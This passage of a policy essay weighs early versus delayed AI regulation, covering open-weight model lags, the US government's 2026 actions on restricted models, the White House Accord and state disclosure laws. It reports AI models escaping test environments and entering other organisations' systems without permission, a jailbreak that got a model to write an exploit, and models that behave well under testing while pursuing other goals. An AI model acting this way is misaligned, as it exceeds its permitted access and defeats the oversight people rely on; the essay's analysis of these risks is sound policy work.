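Cryptography may be a more serious case, because most online communication and payments depend on a few algorithms. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that greatly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

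On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). They had told the US government before publishing the statement. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said there was no immediate threat to the public and that newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

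The companies can still reverse a decision to withhold a method by publishing it later. But if two companies found such weaknesses separately, a third may find them too, and it now knows that there is something to find. Secrecy probably provides time to replace the algorithms rather than permanent safety.

### The evidence on biology

The best experiment on biological risk, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models. About 5% of those with AI completed a core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it, and the difference was not significant.

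The trial is better evidence than a written test, because a model can explain a procedure to someone who still lacks the manual skill to carry it out. It supports the view that practical experience is a barrier. But with so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also tested novices, who may gain less than people with some laboratory training, and used models that were more than a year old by late 2026.

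Anthropic has become more cautious about its newer models. In its September 2026 *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, the company treated that model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns help with weapons that already exist. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons. This suggests that the trial's result may not hold for current models, although it does not prove that anyone could make a weapon with the model's help, because a company can apply a threshold as a precaution.

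If open-weight models took four to seven months to match Opus 5.5's abilities in biology, they would do so between January and April 2027. This is speculative, and AISI warns against generalizing from its hacking results to other fields. Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement of the lag in biology, although that lag matters more for catastrophic risk than any of the figures in the table.

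### Defences, patches and old models

Defenders can use new capabilities too. During the attack by OpenAI's test agents, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that tests by two other companies suggest the model is competitive at some tasks in detecting vulnerabilities and investigating security problems. A small organisation without access to Mythos might have no good alternative to GLM-5.2.

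Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that the benefit to defenders was overstated. Ransomware attackers can change tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot change its systems that quickly. The benefits therefore go mainly to organisations with good security staff, while much of the harm may fall on those without any.

Software companies can also fix the flaws that attackers exploit. The 10,000 vulnerabilities that defenders found with Mythos are a gain from restricted release, but only once someone has written the fixes and users have installed them. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could attack recent versions of Firefox after fixes became public but before users received them. The model failed against Chrome, and the researchers make no claim about whether open models help attackers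 more than defenders overall.

Cryptographers can similarly replace weak algorithms. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), said there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because the world is already replacing its old algorithms. Researchers can discard a weak candidate such as HAWK before anyone depends on it. But new algorithms will not protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded, and if a weakness makes those messages readable, nobody can make them secret again.

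Biological vulnerabilities are much harder to patch than software. A company can send an update to 200 million computers in a week, but people need vaccines or treatments that take months to develop and much longer to produce and distribute. Governments could prepare by monitoring for new diseases, improving the air in buildings and checking orders for dangerous genetic material. These are good ideas whether or not AI is dangerous, but few of them would work quickly if a government started only after a capable model had spread.

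Old models become obsolete as hacking tools. A model that was frightening in 2026 may find few flaws to exploit in software that defenders have checked with much better models by 2029, although hospitals and factories often keep old systems running for years. In biology, a model that could help someone make a known weapon would remain dangerous for as long as people were vulnerable to that weapon. Sometimes an old model stops attracting attention only because newer public models are more dangerous.

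### Open release and concentrated power

Howard opposes licensing because it would concentrate power. He fears that the few companies with full access to very powerful models could become more powerful than any state. He argues that most people would use open models to create and protect, and that a wider range of experts could help find and counter threats. He also warns that the effects of regulating model development "may turn out to be impossible to undo."

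Safety advocates usually give this objection too little weight. Restricting Mythos to selected defenders created the unequal access that Howard dislikes, and a private company chose who got access. But the inequality did not last long, at least for hacking, because GLM-5.3 became available to everyone within six months. Such a short lag leaves governments little time to act, but it also limits how long a leading company can keep a dangerous capability to itself.

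Delaying publication by a few months therefore concentrates power less than a permanent ban would. Delays would be more worrying if one company's lead grew until nobody else could match its abilities for years. Howard's argument would then be strongest, but so would the case for caution, because a model that far ahead could also do the most damage if it were published or stolen.

### Comparing a bad law with a bad release

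A bad law and a bad release can both last a long time, but they differ in who can do something about them.

| | An early AI law that proves mistaken | A dangerous model that becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | Wasted money, delayed products and possibly entrenched companies | From more cyberattacks to, at worst, mass deaths |
| Duration | Less than two years for Colorado's first law; 40 years so far for the American email rule | Copies last indefinitely; the danger lasts until defences catch up |
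| Who can reverse it | A legislature, and sometimes an agency or a court | Nobody can recall the copies, though many people can reduce the harm |

A legislature that regrets a law at least knows what to repeal and has the authority to do it, but no vote can recall a model's weights once they have been released. Advocates of waiting who treat laws and released weights as equally permanent are therefore mistaken.

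However, the asymmetry is smaller than it appears. Repealing a law does not bring back companies that have closed, and if safety rules did hold back nuclear power, repealing them would not bring back the people killed by coal smoke. A law that gave a few companies lasting control over AI might also give them the power to block its repeal. Most published models are not dangerous, and if a model's only dangerous skill is hacking, defenders can eventually repair much of the damage.

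The case for early rules is clearest where defences are slow to put in place and a single misuse could kill very large numbers of people. This describes biological misuse much better than hacking, but the evidence that current models are dangerous is stronger for hacking. A government deciding whether to restrict open release therefore has better evidence about the less severe of the two risks.

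## Whether governments act once the danger is visible

GLM-5.3's weights became public less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos, so a government that waits until a danger is visible may have only months to respond. Ball argued in 2024 that governments would respond in time. In the two-period model, his claim concerns q, the chance that a government that waited acts successfully. The starting value of q is 0.7, and acting early becomes the better choice if q is below 0.5.

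### Ball's three conditions

Supporters of SB 1047 told Ball that anyone who waited for evidence would act too late. In *The Timing of AI Regulation* he replied that they had to believe three things:

- AI models will leap from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe, which he took from SB 1047 to mean about $500 million in damage.
- Nobody will control those models. The first developer might publish the weights or guard a closed model badly, other developers might soon publish an equivalent, or a malicious group might build its own.
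- Policymakers will remain indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the leap the most believable of these claims. But he thought waiting was dangerous only if all three were true, and that believing all three would "defy reason".

He expected governments to react strongly. During the pandemic, the federal government took control of much of daily life within weeks. He thought it could seize every leading AI company's computers and intellectual property under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president wide powers over industry. He admitted that the government deals badly with slow problems such as the national debt, but wrote that when it feels threatened, "it tends to lash out aggressively."

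However, waiting can fail even if only two of the three conditions are true. If a developer publishes a catastrophically dangerous model without warning, even an alert government cannot recall the copies. Waiting can also fail without a leap, if models become dangerous gradually but Congress takes three years to agree on a law. Loss of control is the only condition that failure usually requires, because an indifferent government does no harm if developers keep their models secure and stop misuse. Suppose each condition has a 30% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all three are true is then 2.7%, while the chance that people lose control and at least one of the other two conditions is true is about 15%, nearly six times as high.

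The case against waiting also doesn't require governments to be indifferent, because a government that cares a great deal but acts too late, or does the wrong thing, fails just as badly. Suppose a government is 95% certain to react and its reaction has a 60% chance of working. Then q is 0.57, and the expected loss from waiting is about 54, compared with 60 for acting early. If the reaction has only a 50% chance of working, the expected loss from waiting is 62.

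Ball was right that American law can do little about a malicious group that builds its own model. A lawsuit from California's attorney general would hardly deter Hamas or the Iranian government, for example. But this limit applies equally to early and late rules, so it is no reason to wait.

### The leap and the loss of control

Mythos was much better at hacking than earlier models, though those could already help hackers, and the damage so far has been nowhere near catastrophic. Ball's prediction about control was less accurate. The best models were closed at first, as he expected, but Z.ai published GLM-5.3 within months.

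Ball had also trusted closed developers to notice misuse, because a customer who tries to get past a model's safeguards leaves a trail of suspicious requests. But the incidents of summer 2026 arose in the developers' own tests, so monitoring customers would not have prevented them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI's agents had done something similar to Hugging Face. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier.

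### The government's response to Mythos

The Trump administration moved toward regulating AI after first opposing it. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. By May 2026, officials were discussing a formal government review of new models before release, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to about 120. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models.

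| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 2 June | Trump signs an executive order on advanced AI | 56 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 66 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the restriction | 84 |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord | 175 |
| 3 December | The companies agree to the Accord's first deadlines | 240 |

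In his June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump told the National Security Agency to decide, with the help of classified tests, which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory licence for new models.

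Other parts of the order dealt with defence. Within 30 days, agencies had to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate searching for software flaws and distributing fixes. They also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. These measures are close to what Ball recommends for threats that are already well defined.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected defenders. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

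Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

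Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the cause was a method Amazon researchers had found for getting past Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic said that much weaker models could do the same, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company has an obvious interest in this account, but Lutnick gave no other in his letter.

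Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later Lutnick withdrew the restriction on both models. In return, the company agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity.

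### Speed and its limits

The federal government did act, contrary to what some advocates of early rules had expected. An administration that had mocked AI safety issued an order within eight weeks of Mythos. Ten days later, on 12 June, it sent a letter that took a product used by hundreds of millions of people off the market the same day. Ball's remark about lashing out describes that action rather well.

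But the government acted quickly only where action was easy. It could restrict Fable 5 because Anthropic is an American company and runs the model on computers it controls. The same letter would have had no effect on Kimi K2.7 or GLM-5.2, which came out that month. The June order strengthened defences but did not stop GLM-5.3 from becoming public in September. For open-weight models from abroad, a fast reaction from Washington may hardly raise q.

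Governments are also especially likely to notice the danger of hacking, because it threatens their own systems and they employ experts who can measure it. According to Platformer, the National Security Agency was already using Mythos to search Microsoft products for flaws. Officials might react much more slowly to a danger that falls mainly on the public or that their own agencies cannot test. If AI gave a government more power than its citizens could check, officials might not want to react at all.

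### Secret standards

Critics of early rules fear that legislators will act before they understand the problem. The June restriction suggests that a government can still do this after waiting for evidence. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, calls the result an "ad hoc licensing regime" in which companies can still release models in theory, but only if they satisfy "standards devised in secret and enforced through discretionary executive power". Rinehart had earlier urged regulators to keep their options open, which the government did before using an option he disliked.

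The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, says the Commerce Department did what Trump's order had said it did not authorise. The group also reports critics' complaints that the review process has no written criteria and no appeal, and that companies cannot safely refuse to join a voluntary scheme run by a government that might retaliate. The fear of retaliation had some basis, since the administration had already tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over a Pentagon contract. Platformer mentions a related worry that officials could hold up models whose politics they dislike. In September a coalition was still asking the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

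Lutnick also restricted access to the models by nationality, a poor proxy for the risk of misuse. An American criminal can misuse Fable 5 as easily as a foreign one, and most foreign users are harmless. If Anthropic's tests were right, the government had singled out one model for a weakness that many others shared. An early law from Congress could hardly have targeted the risk less accurately.

The restriction lasted only 18 days, so it avoided lock-in. But like Biden's order, it depended on one person's decision, and an official who can lift a restriction this easily can also impose another.

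Waiting produced some useful technical knowledge. In June 2026 the industry still had no agreed way to judge the seriousness of a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards), and Anthropic and its partners started to draft one. They proposed to score how much ability the technique unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easy it is to find. No tested version of this could have gone into a law in 2024, but Congress did not need one to require officials to give reasons for blocking a model and to let the developer appeal. Someone who favours waiting on technical standards can consistently favour passing that kind of law early, although a determined administration might look for a way around it.

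### The White House Accord

The government responded much more gently to the containment failures of the summer. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that the companies promised to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons
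- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives reports from all of them and makes sure problems get fixed

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Its signatories left open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Basu reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Days later, Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reported that a new task force would have 120 days to study the technology's risks and opportunities.

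The Accord had no deadlines until the task force met the companies on 3 December. Each company must have an internal safety team and an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post). Board reviews are also due that month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

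Supporters of waiting can reasonably see the Accord as a trial. If the audits find real problems, Congress will know more about what to require, and if the audits are useless, there is no law to repeal. But the companies choose their own auditors, and Congress will learn little if the companies keep the results private. The Accord also leaves out Chinese developers, including the one that published GLM-5.3.

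### Congress

In 2024 Ball predicted that evidence of danger would probably push the federal government to act, and that waiting would allow a better bill, based on evidence and aimed at the most likely risks. Eight months after Mythos, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. In October, Baird (2026) wrote in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that Congress was unprepared and far from a consensus with the president about the government's role.

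Baird wanted some measures at once, including government safety reviews, and a commission that would work out the rest and write its first report within six months. Even if Congress had created the commission immediately, the report would have arrived more than a year after Mythos, and Congress would not yet have voted on a bill. One of her models is the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, whose recommendations became law, but that commission began work after thousands of people had died.

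Hashim's forecast that Congress will pass a frontier bill in early 2027 is more optimistic. That would be within the 6 to 18 months Ball had in mind, but several months after GLM-5.3 became public. If a capability spreads in six months, a government that takes 18 months to act will be too late.

### How Ball changed his mind

Ball's record is a good example of waiting that ended when new evidence arrived. He told 80,000 Hours that he first wrote about SB 1047 in an article called "California's effort to strangle AI", about a day after the bill's text came out in February 2024. The amendments softened his opposition, and by the end he thought there was a plausible case for the bill. He remained moderately opposed, partly because he considered its liability provisions premature.

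He supported SB 53 the following year, partly because of OpenAI's o1-preview. He also credited a better understanding between himself and the people behind SB 1047, and SB 53 was a milder bill. He later decided he had been slightly too optimistic about the technique behind o1-preview, but he did not return to his old position.

Few commentators change their minds as openly as Ball did. He saw from o1-preview that AI was improving quickly, and he inferred that the risks might be closer than he had thought. But the model had not shown that AI could cause a catastrophe, and that was the kind of evidence he had asked for in 2024. He was probably right not to wait until the danger was visible.

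Even in this successful case of waiting, the law came slowly. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026, more than 15 months later. Ball says the delay did little harm, because no catastrophe happened in the meantime that SB 1047 would have prevented. That is true, but a year without one was likely even if the risk was serious.

Wiblin told Ball that if governments wait until the last minute, they may not have the rules and institutions ready in time, and they lose the chance to try out a rule and improve it each year. Ball answered that a democratic government is supposed to be reactive, because the people have an impulse and the government responds to it. This may be a good account of democracy, but it does not show that the government will respond soon enough.

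### Barnett's prediction and dangers without warning

Barnett (2023) predicted a strong response before Ball did. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, a forum post from just after Biden signed his order, he argued that AI safety advocates were wrong to assume society would ignore the danger. He thought that dangerous abilities were unlikely to appear without warning signs, and that governments usually regulate frightening new technologies. He did not expect them to do it well, so he urged advocates to spend less effort on getting AI regulated at all and more on making the regulation thoughtful.

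For a while, Barnett looked wrong about the United States. Biden's order, which he had used as evidence, did not last, and from January 2025 until Mythos the federal government mostly moved in the other direction. Events since April 2026 fit his prediction much better, including what he predicted about quality. They also fit Harrison Durland's worry, in a comment on the post, that government action might be delayed, watered down or aimed at less serious risks. The Accord has no penalties, and the early access period in Trump's order shrank from 90 days to 30 before he signed it.

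A more serious objection is that some dangers may give no visible sign. An AI system might behave well whenever people test it and pursue other goals once they rely on it. A thief might copy a model's weights without anyone noticing. A model might help one terrorist spread a disease, and the outbreak would be the first sign. Mythos was an easier case because Anthropic tested its hacking ability and made the results public.

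One reply is that governments can look for a danger before it appears. Another commenter on Barnett's post pointed out that Britain's new AI Safety Institute planned to test models for deception, although nobody had yet found a model deceiving its developers in the way researchers feared. The plan is encouraging, but finding no deception is reassuring only if the tests would have caught a deceptive model that was trying to pass them.

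Hidden dangers may not favour early rules, because legislators cannot see them either. In the two-period model, a hidden danger means a high λ, which by itself favours acting early. But if λ is 0.8 and legislators know so little about the danger that their rule prevents only 20% of the harm instead of 50%, the loss from acting early is about 106, compared with 86 from waiting. An early rule that funds better tests or protects employees who report problems is more likely to work against a hidden danger than one that depends on legislators already knowing what the danger is.

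## Early rules designed to be easy to change

A government can fund better tests or protect employees who report problems without committing itself to one view of what the danger is. Supporters of such measures think governments do not always have to choose between acting and waiting, because some early rules leave later choices open.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock make the fullest case for this. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend generously on the ability to regulate later. In the online version of their essay, Winter and Bullock start from five assumptions:

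- Someone may well develop transformative AI within about ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance.
- Nobody knows how or when it will arrive, or how best to govern it.
- It will matter for national security, so governments will eventually have to oversee it.
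- Governments need years to learn to do this well, so those that wait for certainty may run out of time.

In the version dated 20 April 2026, Winter and Bullock leave out the second assumption. The case for building capacity does not depend on it, since people who expect AI to do more harm than good also want a competent government. But their advice against strict rules does depend on something like it. They offer a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. This is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because we could not have observed a technology that destroyed our society.

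Winter and Bullock recommend that developers publish their safety policies and send more sensitive information to a federal agency in confidence. Independent auditors would later check whether the policies are adequate and whether companies follow them. The law would also protect employees who report a serious danger, even when nobody has broken a rule. They point out that a company could probably have legally released a model like Mythos without warning.

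Other recommendations concern the government. Congress would give CAISI, the American testing body, a permanent legal basis and more money. Agencies would hire more AI experts than they need, and could call on a reserve of private-sector experts in an emergency. Governments would share test results with allies and tell companies which safety information they may exchange without breaking competition law. They would write detailed security standards for protecting model weights, and companies could adopt these standards voluntarily or as a condition of federal contracts.

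Winter and Bullock also apply the argument for waiting to preemption. A federal ban on state AI laws is itself a binding rule, and Congress, which passed only 27 laws in 2023, would find it hard to reverse. They want Congress to decide on a federal policy before it overrides conflicting state laws.

They say that governments should spend almost unlimited money on all this, and that even a 5% chance of a useful result would justify a measure. This reasoning has the same weakness as treating the damage from AI as unlimited. It supports nearly every programme that might help, so a government cannot use it to decide which programmes should get the few experts available.

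### Disclosure laws in three states

Most American law on catastrophic AI risk consists of disclosure requirements. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that after the fight over SB 1047, state legislators turned to bills that relied more on transparency and less on liability. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way to ease the "evidence dilemma" between acting too soon and acting too late. Developers choose their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check what they say. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of experts Newsom brought together after vetoing SB 1047.

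The American Enterprise Institute, the free-market think tank that employs Rinehart, also supports this. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point".

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
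| Companies with the heaviest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents | Same, plus a disclosure statement that large developers file with the state and renew | Same as New York |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
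| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Provision for revision | An agency recommends new definitions every year from 2027 | A new state office can write rules and reports every year | An agency recommends changes every year from 2029 |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the main duties from 2028 |

A framework is a document in which a developer explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous and what it will do if so. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists ten subjects a framework must cover, including the security of unreleased weights and the risks of models the developer uses only internally. Legislators do not have to choose the safeguards, so they are less likely to write the wrong ones into law.

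Lawmakers still have to guess what a serious incident will look like. In Illinois, developers must report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The only other reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, so the law would have required a report only if the agents also deceived OpenAI in this way. California's definition is almost identical and was already in force at the time. The hack became public anyway, but a reporting law that may not cover the best-known warning shot of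 2026 is not providing the evidence it was meant to provide.

Another weakness is that both states can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. A promise to test every model for a month is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate" testing, so a developer's lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague. The Illinois auditors will not solve this, because they check only whether a developer has complied with the law and followed its framework. Winter and Bullock want them to judge whether the framework is adequate as well.

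Someone also has to understand the reports, which go to emergency management agencies in California and Illinois and to the Department of Financial Services in New York. Winter and Bullock doubt that states can make much use of detailed technical information. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help a state see what others had received, but it would still need people qualified to interpret the reports.

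### Whether the burden is negligible

Winter and Bullock say that their measures would place only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. Their best example is a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under Biden. About five companies would each have had to send the department one email every few months, and none of them objected to the basic idea. But each company would also have had to run the tests it reported on, which takes more work than writing the email, so the burden would be negligible only for a company that would have run those tests anyway.

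Illinois requires a large developer to review its framework every year, send the state a summary of internal risks about every three months, and pay its share of the cost of administering the law. The developer also needs an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, with monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and, from 2028, an auditor. If this takes 15 staff at $300,000 each and a $2.5 million audit, the total is $7 million, which is 1.4% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.07% for one that takes in $10 billion. These staffing figures are guesses, but they would have to be several times too low for the cost to seriously threaten a company of either size.

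Companies may worry more about being sued than about the paperwork. Casper and colleagues pointed out that a written warning about a product can help someone sue its maker, and these laws require developers to put such warnings in writing. Illinois exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but a court could probably still order a company to hand over its own copies. Winter and Bullock consider the cost of frivolous whistleblower lawsuits but not the cost of lawsuits that use these written warnings.

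The burden also depends on how much the state laws differ, and Winter and Bullock support state transparency laws only if they are consistent with each other. Lawyers disagree about whether they are. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork, while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and treats them as a national standard in practice. The second description fits the thresholds and main duties better, although the laws do differ on the audit. *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that all three states also let developers meet some duties by complying with equivalent federal standards. Congress could therefore reduce the duplication by creating such standards, without overriding the state laws.

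Reporting duties can reasonably be called "negligible" for the largest developers. Winter and Bullock concede that audits cost more, though they still expect the burden to be fairly small.

### Definitions an agency can update

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which set a threshold of $100 million in training costs. Less than four months later, DeepSeek released R1, whose base model's final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, correcting the threshold would have required a new bill. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define a frontier model and revise the definition regularly, which should make it easier to fix a wrong measure.

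An earlier version of SB 1047 allowed this. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the fixed sum to assure start-ups that the law would never reach them. If an agency can change a definition to catch the next DeepSeek, it can also change it to catch a small company, so flexibility keeps a law up to date but makes it harder to promise anyone an exemption.

California and Illinois chose a weaker arrangement, in which an agency recommends changes and the legislature decides. A yearly report gives legislators an occasion to revisit the law, but the law stays the same if they ignore it. Stronger powers can also go unused. The European Commission left its compute threshold unchanged while experts asked for an update. Agencies also cannot change some definitions. Only legislators can change the EU AI Act's rule that it regulates models rather than companies, although it is often unclear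 whether a modified model counts as a new one with its own duties. In the United States, recent Supreme Court decisions limit how much Congress can leave to agencies.

### Sunset clauses

A law with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters find a majority to renew it, while other laws stay in force until opponents find a majority for repeal. The parts of the Illinois Act that regulate developers have no sunset clause.

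American experience suggests that an expiry date alone does not produce a serious review. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law, under which state agencies would close unless legislators renewed them, and about three dozen states had similar laws by the early 1980s. Many legislatures found the reviews expensive and closed few agencies, and several states later repealed or suspended their laws. Texas has had better results with a permanent commission that has its own staff. Since 1977 its reviews have led legislators to abolish about 40 agencies and reorganise many more.

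Congress has often renewed temporary laws routinely. It created a temporary tax credit for companies' research in 1981, then extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Each expiry date gave companies another reason to lobby. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance powers an expiry date at the end of 2005. Congress debated them and made 14 permanent in 2006. It renewed the other two several times. When they were due to expire in 2015, it ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records under one of them, a programme that Edward Snowden had made public. The deadline forced Congress to act, but Snowden's disclosure did much to change what it decided.

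A useful law can also expire by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits for sharing information about cyberattacks. It had broad support in both parties, but it lapsed at the end of September 2025 during a fight over the federal budget, and Congress didn't revive it until November. An AI reporting law could easily lapse in the same way.

Suppose the two-period model keeps its other starting values, but a sunset clause always removes an early rule that proves unnecessary. This eliminates the expected loss of 22.5 from being stuck with the rule, so the loss from acting early falls from 60 to 37.5, below the 44 from waiting. But if AI proves dangerous and legislators fail to agree on a stronger rule, the old one may lapse too. If it always does, the expected loss rises by 22.5, back to 60. That assumption is too pessimistic, because legislators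 who recognise a danger will often at least renew the rule they have. A sunset clause is therefore worth having if renewal is much easier than reform, particularly if someone has the staff to review the rule before the deadline.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, described another approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer or government decides in advance what it will do if a model shows a particular ability. In one of his examples, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must prevent ordinary users from easily getting that help. Nobody has to pay for the full safeguard until a test shows that the model has the ability.

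A law with a trigger imposes less of a burden if it proves unnecessary, because its safeguards don't take effect unless the danger appears. It also saves time. Congress had passed no comprehensive law eight months after Mythos, whereas a law with a trigger could have taken effect on the day of the test result. In the two-period model, suppose passing such a law adds 1 to the loss and raises q, the chance of acting successfully on a danger seen in time, from 0.7 to 0.9. Ignoring false alarms, the expected loss is then 29, compared with 44 from waiting.

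The law's value then depends on how accurate the test is. If the test misses half of the real dangers, and a reassuring result makes officials so complacent that they deal successfully with only 40% of the dangers it misses, q averages 0.65. The expected loss is then 49, which is higher than it would be without such a law. A test could miss a danger because the model behaves differently when it is being tested, or because someone makes the model more capable after its release, as Z.ai did with the base model behind GLM-5.2.

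Commitments that companies write for themselves can also weaken when competition is strong, which is probably when they matter most. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework and said it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

The state laws partly address this. Illinois requires developers to describe the thresholds they use to recognise dangerous abilities and the safeguards that follow, and it can fine them for not following their frameworks. In effect, the state enforces if-then commitments that the companies wrote. A company about to cross a threshold can still raise it, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, though the publicity may discourage this.

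### Expertise before it is needed

Building government expertise commits a country to less than any of these rules does, because testers and engineers can study whatever danger appears. It also makes regulatory capture harder. If better preparation raises q from 0.7 to 0.8, the expected loss from waiting falls from 44 to 36, even if the government passes no other rule. Supporters of waiting therefore have little reason to oppose building this expertise, and many companies already support it. Winter and Bullock note that OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for a larger role for CAISI.

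However, this support has produced little money or law. Winter and Bullock report that Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and they consider even that far too little. Private companies can pay many times a government salary. An expert who has spent two years preparing for powers that Congress never grants may also leave, taking much of the government's knowledge with them. Expertise is also of limited use without information, so this design works best alongside reporting rules.

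### Growth, misuse and repeal

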